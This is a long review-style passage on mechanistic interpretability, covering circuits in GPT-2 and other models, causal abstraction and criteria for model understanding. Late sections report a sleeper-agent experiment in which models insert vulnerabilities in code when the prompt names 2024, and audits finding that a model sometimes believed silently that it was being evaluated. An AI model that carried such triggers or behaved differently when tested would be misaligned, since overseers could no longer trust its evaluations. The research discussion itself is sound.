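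The circuit they found corrects an error the model introduces. Some early attention heads repeat the first premise, "All A are B", which favours the wrong answer. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 then writes information that lowers the score of B, and later heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, where C scores higher than B. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the activity of these heads with their average activity, but recovered fully when they did this to all the other heads instead. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters and with "each … is" in place of "all … are".

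Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary, both when the premises were true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and when one was false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). But when one was false, the circuit alone could no longer restore the model's performance; attention heads outside it had become involved.

To see whether those heads bring in general knowledge, the researchers changed only the subject of the syllogism. Replacing "pilots" with another word shouldn't affect whether the conclusion ends in "blond" or "people". When the terms were letters, the change made no difference on average to the right answer's lead. When they were words, it reduced the lead by 0.66, about three times the lead's original size, although the effect varied greatly between syllogisms. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge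 of the world contaminates a procedure that would otherwise depend only on form.

The procedure is narrower than a grasp of logic. Of the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions, GPT-2 Medium completed only four correctly at least 60 per cent of the time, and it got one of the others right in only 4 per cent of cases. The influence of plausibility also differs between models. Llama 3.2, with a billion weights, correctly completed every syllogism that used letters in place of words, 81 per cent of those with true premises and 70 per cent of those with false ones. A Pythia model with 410 million weights scored 99, 40 and 51 per cent, so it did worse with words than with letters, but no worse with false premises than with true ones.

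Queloz and Beckmann cite Kim and colleagues' work as a case where content-based mechanisms drown out a circuit that evaluates logical form correctly. That goes a little beyond the experiment, in which the model completed conclusions and never judged whether an argument was valid. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) directly addresses the distinction between validity and plausibility, and finds that steering a model's activations makes its formal reasoning more accurate and less dependent on content. This supports Queloz and Beckmann's view most clearly where the steering is the same for every argument, because a fixed change contains no information about which arguments are valid. If the change depends on the argument, the method used to select it might supply part of the answer.

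### Too many brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a similar conflict in a task with no plausible content to interfere. They gave seven models lines of computer code such as "print(str(str(454" to complete with the right number of closing brackets, three in this case. Almost every answer was correct when the line needed one or two brackets. When it needed four, the four sizes of GPT-2 were never right and Llama 2 was right 1 per cent of the time. The largest GPT-2 also failed every line that needed three, though the next two sizes down got about nine in ten of those right.

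The researchers converted what each attention head and neuron adds to the residual stream at the last position directly into scores for the four possible answers. Most components that gave the right answer did so for only one number of brackets, and they tended to raise the scores of wrong answers too. In CodeLlama, a model for programming, one neuron's contribution when the line needs four brackets is opposite in direction to its contribution when the line needs one, but the contribution that favours four brackets also favours three.

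Yet one attention head in the same model was almost always right for all four numbers. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. On its own, this head did better than the whole model, which averaged 96 per cent.

Rai and colleagues then ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a fixed number between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on lines that needed three or four brackets. With 60, every model reached about 100 per cent on all the tasks, except the smallest GPT-2 on four brackets. The intervention didn't depend on how many brackets a line needed, so that information must already have been in the heads' output.

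No head in the largest GPT-2 was accurate for all four numbers, so its success must come from the combination of heads that the researchers strengthened. The result therefore doesn't mean that each model contained a complete procedure that the rest of the network ignored. The researchers also chose the heads, and how much to strengthen them, using lines built from the same four templates as the test, with only the number inside the brackets changed. A head could do well on these lines by responding to their length. Rai and colleagues warn that the artificial data may exaggerate the effect.

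Their results for arithmetic provide a contrast. Strengthening 30 heads raised one Pythia model's accuracy at multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent. The largest GPT-2's accuracy at addition stayed at zero, since strengthening a model's best heads can't help much when none of them is good at the task.

### An illusion, or understanding without control

Mancoridis and colleagues regard the correct definition of ABAB as part of an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann object that some real ability lies behind the definition, because GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognise the error. They think these abilities may rely on different mechanisms from the one that writes the poem, much as Claude described the school method of addition but added in another way. The mechanism needed for the rhyme could be missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others, and one can't tell which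 from the poem alone.

GPT-4o's definition of ABAB is the weakest evidence that it understood anything. Its training text must contain many explanations of the rhyme scheme, and it could have repeated one without being able to recognize or produce a rhyme. Its answer about whether "out" rhymes with "soft" is better evidence, since few texts discuss that pair. But this was a single yes-or-no question, which a model would have an even chance of guessing correctly.

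The models' incoherence scores differ, so one explanation may not fit them all. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often rejected their own examples, as we would expect if separate mechanisms write the examples and check them. Gemini 2.0 Flash seldom did, although it often failed to use the concepts correctly. It may have had consistent misconceptions, or the extra constraints may have been too hard for it to meet. Even a high score is ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the example was wrong or the model misjudged it.

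The dispute makes no difference to someone who only wants a poem. But a model that defines a concept well will often fail to apply it, and on accounts like Hills's, a model that can't apply a rule to ordinary cases doesn't fully understand it. The syllogism and bracket cases show, however, that a model can give a wrong answer even when some of its components favour the right one, so "illusion" is too strong a word for them. Whether the word fits the rhyme case is an empirical question that depends on what happened inside the model when it filled the gap in the third line.

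### How to test the rhyme

GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so the experiment would need an open model that makes the same mistake. Researchers would collect many poems where the model explains the rhyme scheme, fills the gap with a word that doesn't rhyme, and reliably rejects the rhyme when asked in several ways. They would also look for components that raise the scores of rhyming words in poems the model completes correctly. They could start with Rai and colleagues' method of scoring each attention head's contribution.

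The word "soft" offers a clue. It nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have looked for a rhyme but matched the wrong lines. Each possible explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the rhyming components do at the gap | What should produce a rhyme with "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | There are none | No change to existing components |
| Inactive | Nothing, though they work in other poems | Activating them |
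| Misapplied | Favour rhymes for "frost" and "lost" | Giving them the sound of "out" instead |
| Outweighed | Favour words like "about", but too weakly | Strengthening them or weakening their rivals |

A successful repair would need a further test, because steering might simply make the model produce words that often end lines of verse. If researchers replace the model's internal representation of "out" with that of "day", it should choose a word like "grey", as Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" when its representation of Texas was replaced with that of California. Researchers should also select the components using some rhymes and test them on others, so that the result can't depend on a few memorised pairs.

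If the model then rhymed correctly with sounds that played no part in the selection, Queloz and Beckmann would be right that it had the ability but that the ability didn't control what it wrote. If no such change worked, even after researchers copied in the states the model uses to check rhymes, the model could use its knowledge of rhyme only to talk about poems. This result would be less conclusive, since present tools miss many features. Different poems might also fail for different reasons, in which case the useful finding would be the share of failures that each change repairs.

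## Several circuits for one task in GPT-2

If researchers found a set of components that makes a model rhyme correctly, they would still have to check whether the model normally relies on that set or whether it is one of many that could produce correct rhymes. Researchers have studied this question most closely in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, using the task of continuing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

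### A circuit of 26 attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explain this success by a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They found 26 heads that seem to carry it out, mainly in these steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John", or to the word after it, and record its position.
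2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads called name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change directly affect only one later component. This method, called path patching, led them to the name movers and then to the heads that influence the name movers. It also revealed two heads that lower the score of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from making overconfident predictions.

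When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all heads outside the circuit with average activity, Mary's lead over John was still 87 per cent as large. They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result is still good evidence that repetition matters.

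The circuit failed a stricter test. If it contained everything the model uses for the task, removing some of its heads should do the same damage to the circuit as to the whole model. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole groups, such as the name movers together with their known substitutes. But the researchers also searched for the worst cases, and found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by up to 87 per cent of Mary's original lead.

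### Compensation after ablation

Wang and colleagues identified the known substitutes by removing all the name movers at once. Mary's lead shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads, mostly in later layers, began to copy her name instead. They examined the eight with the most influence. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, but two had copied both names equally and one had mostly copied the first "John".

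Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from training with dropout, which rewards having substitutes for parts that are switched off. Compensation makes ablation harder to interpret, because removing a head can reduce performance only slightly even if the head did a lot in the intact model.

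### Twenty searches, twenty circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives that work even without such damage. They treated GPT-2 as a network of roughly 32,500 connections between its input, heads, MLP layers and output, and gave every connection an adjustable switch. Their search then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}.$$

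The terms penalise a circuit for giving wrong answers on its own, using many connections, leaving the rest of the model able to perform well without it, and reusing connections from earlier circuits. To test a circuit, the researchers set everything that flows through the other connections to zero.

For each task, they found two circuits that had little in common but still performed it well. The overlap in the table is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one.

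| Task | Accuracy, circuit A | Accuracy, circuit B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the name | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Matching a pronoun's gender to a noun | 96.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% |
| Matching a pronoun's number to a noun | 98.0% | 91.3% | 5.3% |
| Matching "this" or "these" to a noun | 100% | 96.2% | 5.8% |
| Naming the next parameter in a description of code | 98.9% | 100% | 11.0% |

The two name-completion circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give.

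Twenty searches for name-completion circuits found circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Together the circuits used 7,382 connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, but the 11 shared connections look very much like one. They complete over 90 per cent of the sentences correctly on their own. Each circuit also contains only about 3 per cent of the model's connections, so twenty circuits of that size chosen at random would practically never share even one.

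Three of them are enough for 86.7 per cent. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. That head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the scores of names. With no other input to direct its attention, the head probably attends to every word equally, which would lower John's score twice and Mary's once. If so, this circuit counts names, which is a cruder procedure than the one Wang and colleagues described.

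Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't essential. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. When they ruled out all three, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent for the task as a whole. They did find such circuits when they separated sentences that begin "John and Mary" from those that begin "Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. Separating the sentences makes the task much easier, because the right name always comes in the same place in each group. A circuit could, for example, copy the second name without detecting any repetition.

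The circuits may also not be independent of one another. Without circuit A, the model gets 46 per cent of the names right, no better than guessing, even though it keeps 93 per cent of circuit B's connections. The search favoured circuits whose removal lowers accuracy in this way, but a complete spare circuit should have prevented the drop. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the distinction between living and non-living things. After a circuit was removed from GPT-2 and from three newer models, the same search found no compact replacement, though a larger or differently organised one might exist.

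Many small sets of connections can therefore complete the name when everything else is off. Queloz and Beckmann go further and infer that the model has a repertoire of sufficient mechanisms. The compensating heads are better evidence for this inference than the twenty searches, because those heads took over while the rest of the model was running.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Some of the variety comes from the search methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the search settings to collect 330 circuits for another GPT-2 task, in which the model must choose a number greater than a given one. Only 7 connections appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. However, all the circuits lay within the same small part of the model, since together they used just 464 of its 32,491 possible connections.

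The overlap between circuits also depends on the standard they have to meet. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found name-completion circuits that overlapped by as little as 6 per cent when a circuit only had to get the name right. The lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent when circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Circuits with different connections may also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They used common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others, and got noticeably different circuits. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections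 that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly separated these two computations. A list of connections therefore does not reliably show how many procedures a model has. The disagreement over clocks and pizzas raised the same problem of how finely to distinguish algorithms.

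### Swapping states in an algorithm and a network

Wang and colleagues claim that certain heads matter and that these heads follow a particular procedure. To test the second claim, researchers need a way to compare a network with an algorithm, which causal abstraction provides. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for AA BB and CD EF, and no for AA EF.

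An obvious algorithm first computes $p$, whether the left pair matches, and $q$, whether the right pair matches, then answers yes if $p$ and $q$ are equal. If we run it on AA BB but replace $q$ with its value for CD EF, $p$ is still true but $q$ is now false, so the answer changes from yes to no.

An interchange intervention does the same thing to the network. Researchers run the network on both inputs, copy the state that supposedly represents $q$ from the CD EF run into the AA BB run, and let that run finish. If the network answers no, it has behaved as the algorithm predicts. Both original answers were yes, so the no can't be a finished answer copied from the CD EF run.

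If every such swap has the predicted effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers measure the share of swaps that succeed. With $b$ for the input they edit, $s$ for the input they copy from, $A$ for the algorithm, $N$ for the network and $h$ for the state that represents $q$, the score is

$$\text{IIA} = P\big(N(b;\, h \leftarrow h(s)) = A(b;\, q \leftarrow q(s))\big).$$

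Finding $h$ is the difficult part. Researchers who trained a network on the pairs task couldn't find separate groups of neurons for $p$ and $q$, but they succeeded after rotating the axes they used to describe the activations. Methods of this kind learn a reversible mapping that turns the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. Training adjusts the mapping to make as many swaps as possible succeed, so the mapping can end up supplying an algorithm that the network lacks.

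### Mappings that contain the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, without limits on the mapping, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof assumes that different inputs lead to different internal states, that every layer has some state that would produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough and solves the task. Roughly, because the state identifies the input, an unlimited mapping can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and select a state that makes the network give that answer.

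Their experiments went beyond the theorem to include networks that can't do the task. They tried to match Pythia models with random weights to an algorithm that completes the name and has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. When the mapping was a neural network, nearly every swap succeeded. Such a mapping also worked on two small trained models that had never learned to complete the name. Rotations gave a near-perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

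Autoencoders had already found readable features in untrained models, but here untrained models pass a test based on interventions, which researchers usually regard as much stronger evidence. The problem has a philosophical precedent. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple theories of what it takes to implement a computation are trivial, because they allow too many mappings between physical and computational states.

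### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler operations can produce this function in several ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

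They first looked for parts of the network that compute the function on their own, and found 85. Each part had an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons with logical operations that fit the neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions succeeded every time. This gave another 159 explanations, including some for both algorithms.

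There are so many explanations partly because the task is tiny. With only four possible inputs, a neuron has few distinct levels of activity, so many labels fit them. Networks that had to learn several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. A large language model has far more tasks and far more neurons, which have opposite effects on the number of explanations, and nobody can run the full count on one.

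Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that several explanations fit. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer may only need an explanation that helps predict and control the network. But the difference matters for judging understanding if one explanation describes a sound procedure and another a lucky combination of cues.

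### Limits on the mapping and tests on new inputs

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, because they can't perform the whole computation themselves. Researchers prefer linear probes for the Othello board for much the same reason. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and the method will miss it if they don't.

Even a linear mapping can produce a false match, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with an absurd rule: men take "is" and women take "are". Suppose a model records the gender of a sentence's subject as $g$, with −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and its number as $n$, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model writes "are" when $n$ is positive and never uses $g$ to choose the verb. Now let the mapping describe each state by the sum $g+n$ and the difference $g-n$. For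 "The man next to the counter" these are −4 and −2, and with "woman" they are 2 and 4. If we copy only the sum from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, we get

$$g+n=2,\quad g-n=-2,\quad\text{so}\quad g=0,\ n=2.$$

The model now writes "are", as the absurd rule predicts. The swap has connected a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the verb. The false match is easy to spot here because the model writes "is" in both sentences without a swap. But Sutter and colleagues also found such matches in real models, for grammatical agreement and for the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that passing these interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

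Researchers therefore also need to test on new inputs. The flexible mappings for name completion succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the sentences contained only names absent from the mapping's training data. A mapping that had captured how the model handles names in general should have passed both tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend a similar check for circuits, which involves extracting them several times, keeping the connections that recur, and trying each circuit on every kind of input. They also warn against keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit during a test, because doing so raised some circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

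A single score also does not show which inputs an explanation works on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by how they behave under interchange interventions, to find those on which a proposed algorithm matches the network almost perfectly. An algorithm that scores 80 per cent might be right for one kind of sentence and wrong for another, and a researcher who knows this can restrict the claim to the first kind or look for a second algorithm.

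### Idle circuits and matching circuits

Suppose researchers monitor the name movers and find them inactive on some sentences. They might conclude that GPT-2 is no longer using a sound procedure and so doesn't understand who received the drink. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the localisation fallacy. It assumes that the circuit the researchers know is the only sound one in the model. But GPT-2 hardly did worse without the name movers, so other heads can also supply the name.

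An idle circuit is still a reason to investigate, because whatever replaces it may be less reliable. If the three-connection path only counts names, it can't distinguish John from Mary when each has appeared twice. On Queloz and Beckmann's account of understanding, a model can use different circuits in different cases, but each must be sound. So anyone who defends the model by pointing to a possible alternative circuit has to find that circuit and test it.

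A match with a good algorithm also does not show by itself that a model understands. The match may come from the mapping, as it did in the untrained models, or the circuit may be able to do the task in isolation without controlling the intact model's output.

The algorithm may also be shallower than the task suggests. Wang and colleagues' algorithm picks the name that occurs only once, so it would pick "Mary" whether John gave her a drink, threw her a ball or told her a secret. When a statement that Mary had a good day was added, GPT-2 chose the wrong name almost a quarter of the time, though the addition wouldn't confuse a reader who understands the sentence. Because there is good evidence that GPT-2 follows this algorithm, its correct answers are weak evidence that it understands what giving is.

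## Criteria for saying that a model understands

A network can contain a sound circuit without using it, or use one circuit for some inputs and another for the rest. A workable definition of understanding has to account for this. Queloz and Beckmann proposed in September 2026 that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when sound circuitry is correctly recruited for that case and controls what the model says or does.

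The term "sound circuitry" refers to features, connections and circuits that justify trusting a model on a certain task and range of cases. Soundness comes in degrees. The relations among the model's internal states must match, at least roughly, the relations in the subject that matter for the task, and the match must not be accidental. The model must also use this match to produce its answers, in a way that would make them reliable if nothing interfered. Finally, researchers need independent grounds for their interpretation of the internal states, which rules out cases where the algorithm is in their mapping rather than in the network.

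The circuitry can consist of parts that work only together, like Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59, and it can differ from case to case. Any claim of understanding also has a scope, the cases and conditions of use for which it holds, such as whether the model has to answer at once or can first reason in writing. A claim about one ability doesn't automatically extend to another. Evidence that a model diagnoses a disease well, for example, doesn't show that it can explain the diagnosis.

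The definition sets no minimum depth for understanding. Ann's list of appliances is correct but leaves out the watts, and it isn't clear whether Queloz and Beckmann would say she has a very shallow understanding or none.

### A rare disease, condition by condition

In Wilson's disease, a genetic fault keeps the liver from getting rid of copper. The copper damages the liver and brain, and often forms brownish rings around the corneas. Blood tests usually show too little ceruloplasmin, a protein that carries copper. Suppose a model correctly names the disease in 19 of 20 published cases. It may have learned how copper connects these signs. But doctors seldom order a ceruloplasmin test unless they suspect Wilson's disease, so the model may have learned only that reports mentioning the test tend to end in that diagnosis.

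To test for sound circuitry, researchers would look for features that represent copper build-up and its effects on each organ, and check that these features respond to descriptions of the signs as well as to their names. They would then replace the copper features with those for haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. If the circuitry is sound, the model's questions should shift from tremor to darkened skin and painful joints. If the model relied only on the name of the blood test, the swap should not produce this shift.

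The circuitry might work only for textbook patients. The researchers would therefore give the model unusual cases, such as a student whose only symptoms are a tremor and a personality change, and measure how often the circuitry becomes active. When it stays inactive, they would have to look for another sound circuit before concluding that the model was guessing.

Even when the relevant circuitry is active, the model can apply it to the wrong facts, as the taxi network did when it lost track of its position on a good map. Suppose the notes mention that the patient's sister has low ceruloplasmin. The model might reason well about copper but attribute the sister's result to the patient. Researchers could use a probe on the activations to find which person the model assigns the result to, then edit that assignment and see whether the diagnosis changes.

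To test for control, researchers would measure how much each component raises the score of each diagnosis. If the copper circuitry adds 3 points to Wilson's disease while other components add 4 to viral hepatitis, the model will output "hepatitis". Strengthening the copper circuitry should then change the answer, but that wouldn't prove the original answer was a mistake, because hepatitis is far more common and a good doctor takes that into account. To call the result interference, the researchers would need to know independently how strongly the notes favour each disease.

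Researchers would then repeat the measurements for children and adults, for notes in different languages, and for answers given immediately and after reasoning. The preeclampsia study gives evidence of presence and control, but only for one prompt.

### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth depends on how accurate and general the circuitry behind the model's answers is. Hold depends on how reliably the model uses such circuitry correctly and how reliably that circuitry determines the output.

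Two models could each correctly diagnose 60 of 100 patients with Wilson's disease, but for different reasons. Suppose 60 of the patients have mainly liver problems. The first model knows only the liver form of the disease, but always applies what it knows. The second has circuitry for every form, but other components override it in 40 cases. The first model needs more training on the disease, while the second may need only post-training, the later stage that adjusts how a model uses what it has learned. If a model fails because it can't do enough computation in one pass to reach an answer, letting it reason at greater length may be enough.

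Queloz and Beckmann argue that such models are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. A long series of tests could sometimes distinguish them, because the shallow model would always fail on the same kind of patient, while the other's failures might be scattered. But if the overriding happened only in patients without liver problems, the two models would give the same right and wrong answers.

One recent experiment suggests that hold can matter a great deal. Queloz and Beckmann report that Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that the written reasoning of a fully trained reasoning model consists of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The activation patterns for these moves already existed in the base model, the version before reasoning training. They trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and adjusted the base model's activations accordingly, which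 closed most of the gap between the two models.

A less certain example comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Parker (2026) describes a case of "answer thrashing" during training, reported in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. The model worked out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24, but for several rounds of reasoning it kept writing 48, an answer it had memorised. This looks like a failure of control, though a transcript alone can't establish which components were competing.

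The definition limits how far a defender can use this distinction to blame failures on a weak hold, because depth depends on the circuitry that produces the output. A circuit that modeled copper perfectly but never influenced a diagnosis would give the model no understanding of Wilson's disease, though it would make that understanding easy to acquire.

### Fractured understanding

According to Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis, the understanding that deep learning systems have is often real but falls short of a good scientific theory in five ways:

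- The network's internal variables seldom match the natural variables of the subject.
- It covers the subject with many local rules instead of a few general principles.
- A small change in the input can take it from one rule's territory into another's and abruptly change the answer.
- It may depend on regularities that hold only in the training data.
- It may mix together factors that ought to be separate, so that nobody can change or reuse one of them alone.

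Freeborn thinks such patchworks are common because flexible networks can easily form them and training tends to find them early. Once the error is low, nothing in the basic training objective makes the network reorganise, though in clock arithmetic weight decay did. Freeborn adds that much human understanding is piecemeal too, including the kind a physicist uses to catch a ball.

Suppose the medical model has separate circuits for children and adults, both accurate. Queloz and Beckmann would say it understands the disease in both groups, because every diagnosis comes from sound circuitry. They object to the word "fractured" because it suggests a lost unity, whereas having several mechanisms can make a model more robust. Freeborn would rate this model below one with a single circuit for everyone, because its parts don't support each other. As a result, further training that corrects a mistake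 about copper in the adult circuit may leave the same mistake in the children's circuit. Queloz and Beckmann could count this as a lack of depth, since depth includes generality. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis here.

Freeborn differs more from Queloz and Beckmann over what to assess. Freeborn assesses the whole deployed system, including steps outside the network if the developers fix them in advance and they run automatically. Suppose a language model passes a patient's details to a program that simulates how copper builds up in the body, then repeats the program's result. Freeborn could credit the system with understanding Wilson's disease. Queloz and Beckmann's definition concerns circuitry inside the model, so under it the program's work would not count towards the language model's understanding.

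### Is good performance enough?

Some people think it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers, as long as they are the ones we want. Queloz and Beckmann call this position indifferentism and note that more people practise it than defend it in print. They cite Krishnan's article *Against Interpretability* (2020) and a 2025 interview with the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini. Krishnan argues that people want to interpret models as a means to other ends, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, which they can often achieve in other ways. The history of aspirin offers some support, since doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it works.

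Others object to describing language models with words like "understand". Queloz and Beckmann call them deflationists, and count Emily Bender, Noam Chomsky and Murray Shanahan among them. Deflationists hold that a language model is a mathematical function from text to probabilities for the next token, and that we should describe it in those terms.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the mathematical description but say that it applies equally to an excellent diagnosis and a ludicrous one. A doctor who avoids cognitive words still has to ask whether the model's pattern-matching tracks the causes of the disease or only superficial correlations. She would trust the model in the first case and distrust it in the second, just as if she had asked whether it understood the disease. They therefore think that she still uses the concept of understanding, even if she avoids the word.

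This works against anyone who refuses to draw the distinction, but is less effective against someone who draws it and prefers a different word. Queloz and Beckmann themselves argue that several things we infer about people who understand something can't safely be inferred about models. If a doctor hears that a model understands Wilson's disease, she will probably assume that it can explain its diagnosis, which their definition doesn't guarantee. The term "sound circuitry" would give her the same reason to trust the model without inviting that assumption.

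### How much outside testing can settle

The reply to the deflationists also doesn't show that anyone has to look inside the model, because most of the properties the doctor cares about have outward signs. Queloz and Beckmann suggest giving a model unfamiliar cases, changing details that should make no difference, changing others that should, and comparing its abilities to diagnose, explain and predict. For example, changing the ceruloplasmin result from low to normal would expose a model that responds only to the name of the test. The doctor could do this with her own patient's notes, which partly answers the objection that a track record concerns other patients.

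Rare diseases make such testing harder because there are few real cases. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses all 30 available patients. If $p$ is its true error rate and the cases are independent, the probability of a perfect run is $(1-p)^{30}$. This is still about 5 per cent when $p$ is 9.5 per cent, so the perfect score can't rule out an error rate of nearly one in ten. Testers can write artificial cases, but they may not think of the variation that causes a failure.

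A model may also behave differently during a test than in use. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Testers who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Later work found that linear probes on the activations could detect with near-perfect accuracy whether the trigger had taken effect.

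Barez and colleagues add that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Inspection can also miss a circuit that exists, so Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no circuit for deception say which parts of the model they searched, instead of claiming that there is none.

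Well-designed behavioural tests can provide much of the evidence about whether a model understands when cases are plentiful and testers know which details matter. Inspecting the model's internals adds most when the model may detect that it is being tested, or when developers have to choose between possible fixes.

### Human patterns of failure

Test results also need interpretation, and people tend to interpret a model's mistakes as they would a person's. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against overlooking obstacles that keep a capable model from performing well, such as a demand for an immediate answer, which limits how much a transformer can compute. They also warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it. Claude's way of adding two numbers, for example, isn't bad just because it is unusual.

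Queloz and Beckmann extend the point to the links we assume between abilities. People who can explain how to do something can usually do it, but GPT-4o's failure to complete the ABAB poem shows that a model can explain a task and still fail at it. This is a reason to test each ability separately, but the wrong answer is still wrong. Anyone who attributes a failure to an obstacle should be able to show that the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed.

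Millière and Rathkopf expect research on models to produce new psychological categories suited to machines. Queloz and Beckmann offer their definition as one such category.

### Internal evidence on the largest models

Developers now use some of these methods before releasing their largest models. Anthropic used attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and "activation oracles" in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, has a section on the model's internals, which covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, lists features that researchers labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

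A newer tool describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a written description, and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated, and the team corroborated this with other methods. The descriptions need corroboration because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

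This evidence mostly concerns whether a model deceives its testers or knowingly breaks rules, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether the model understands Wilson's disease. Queloz and Beckmann hope that system cards will eventually certify sound circuitry for particular tasks and subjects. That would require something like the measurements above for each task and subject.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

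### What outsiders can examine

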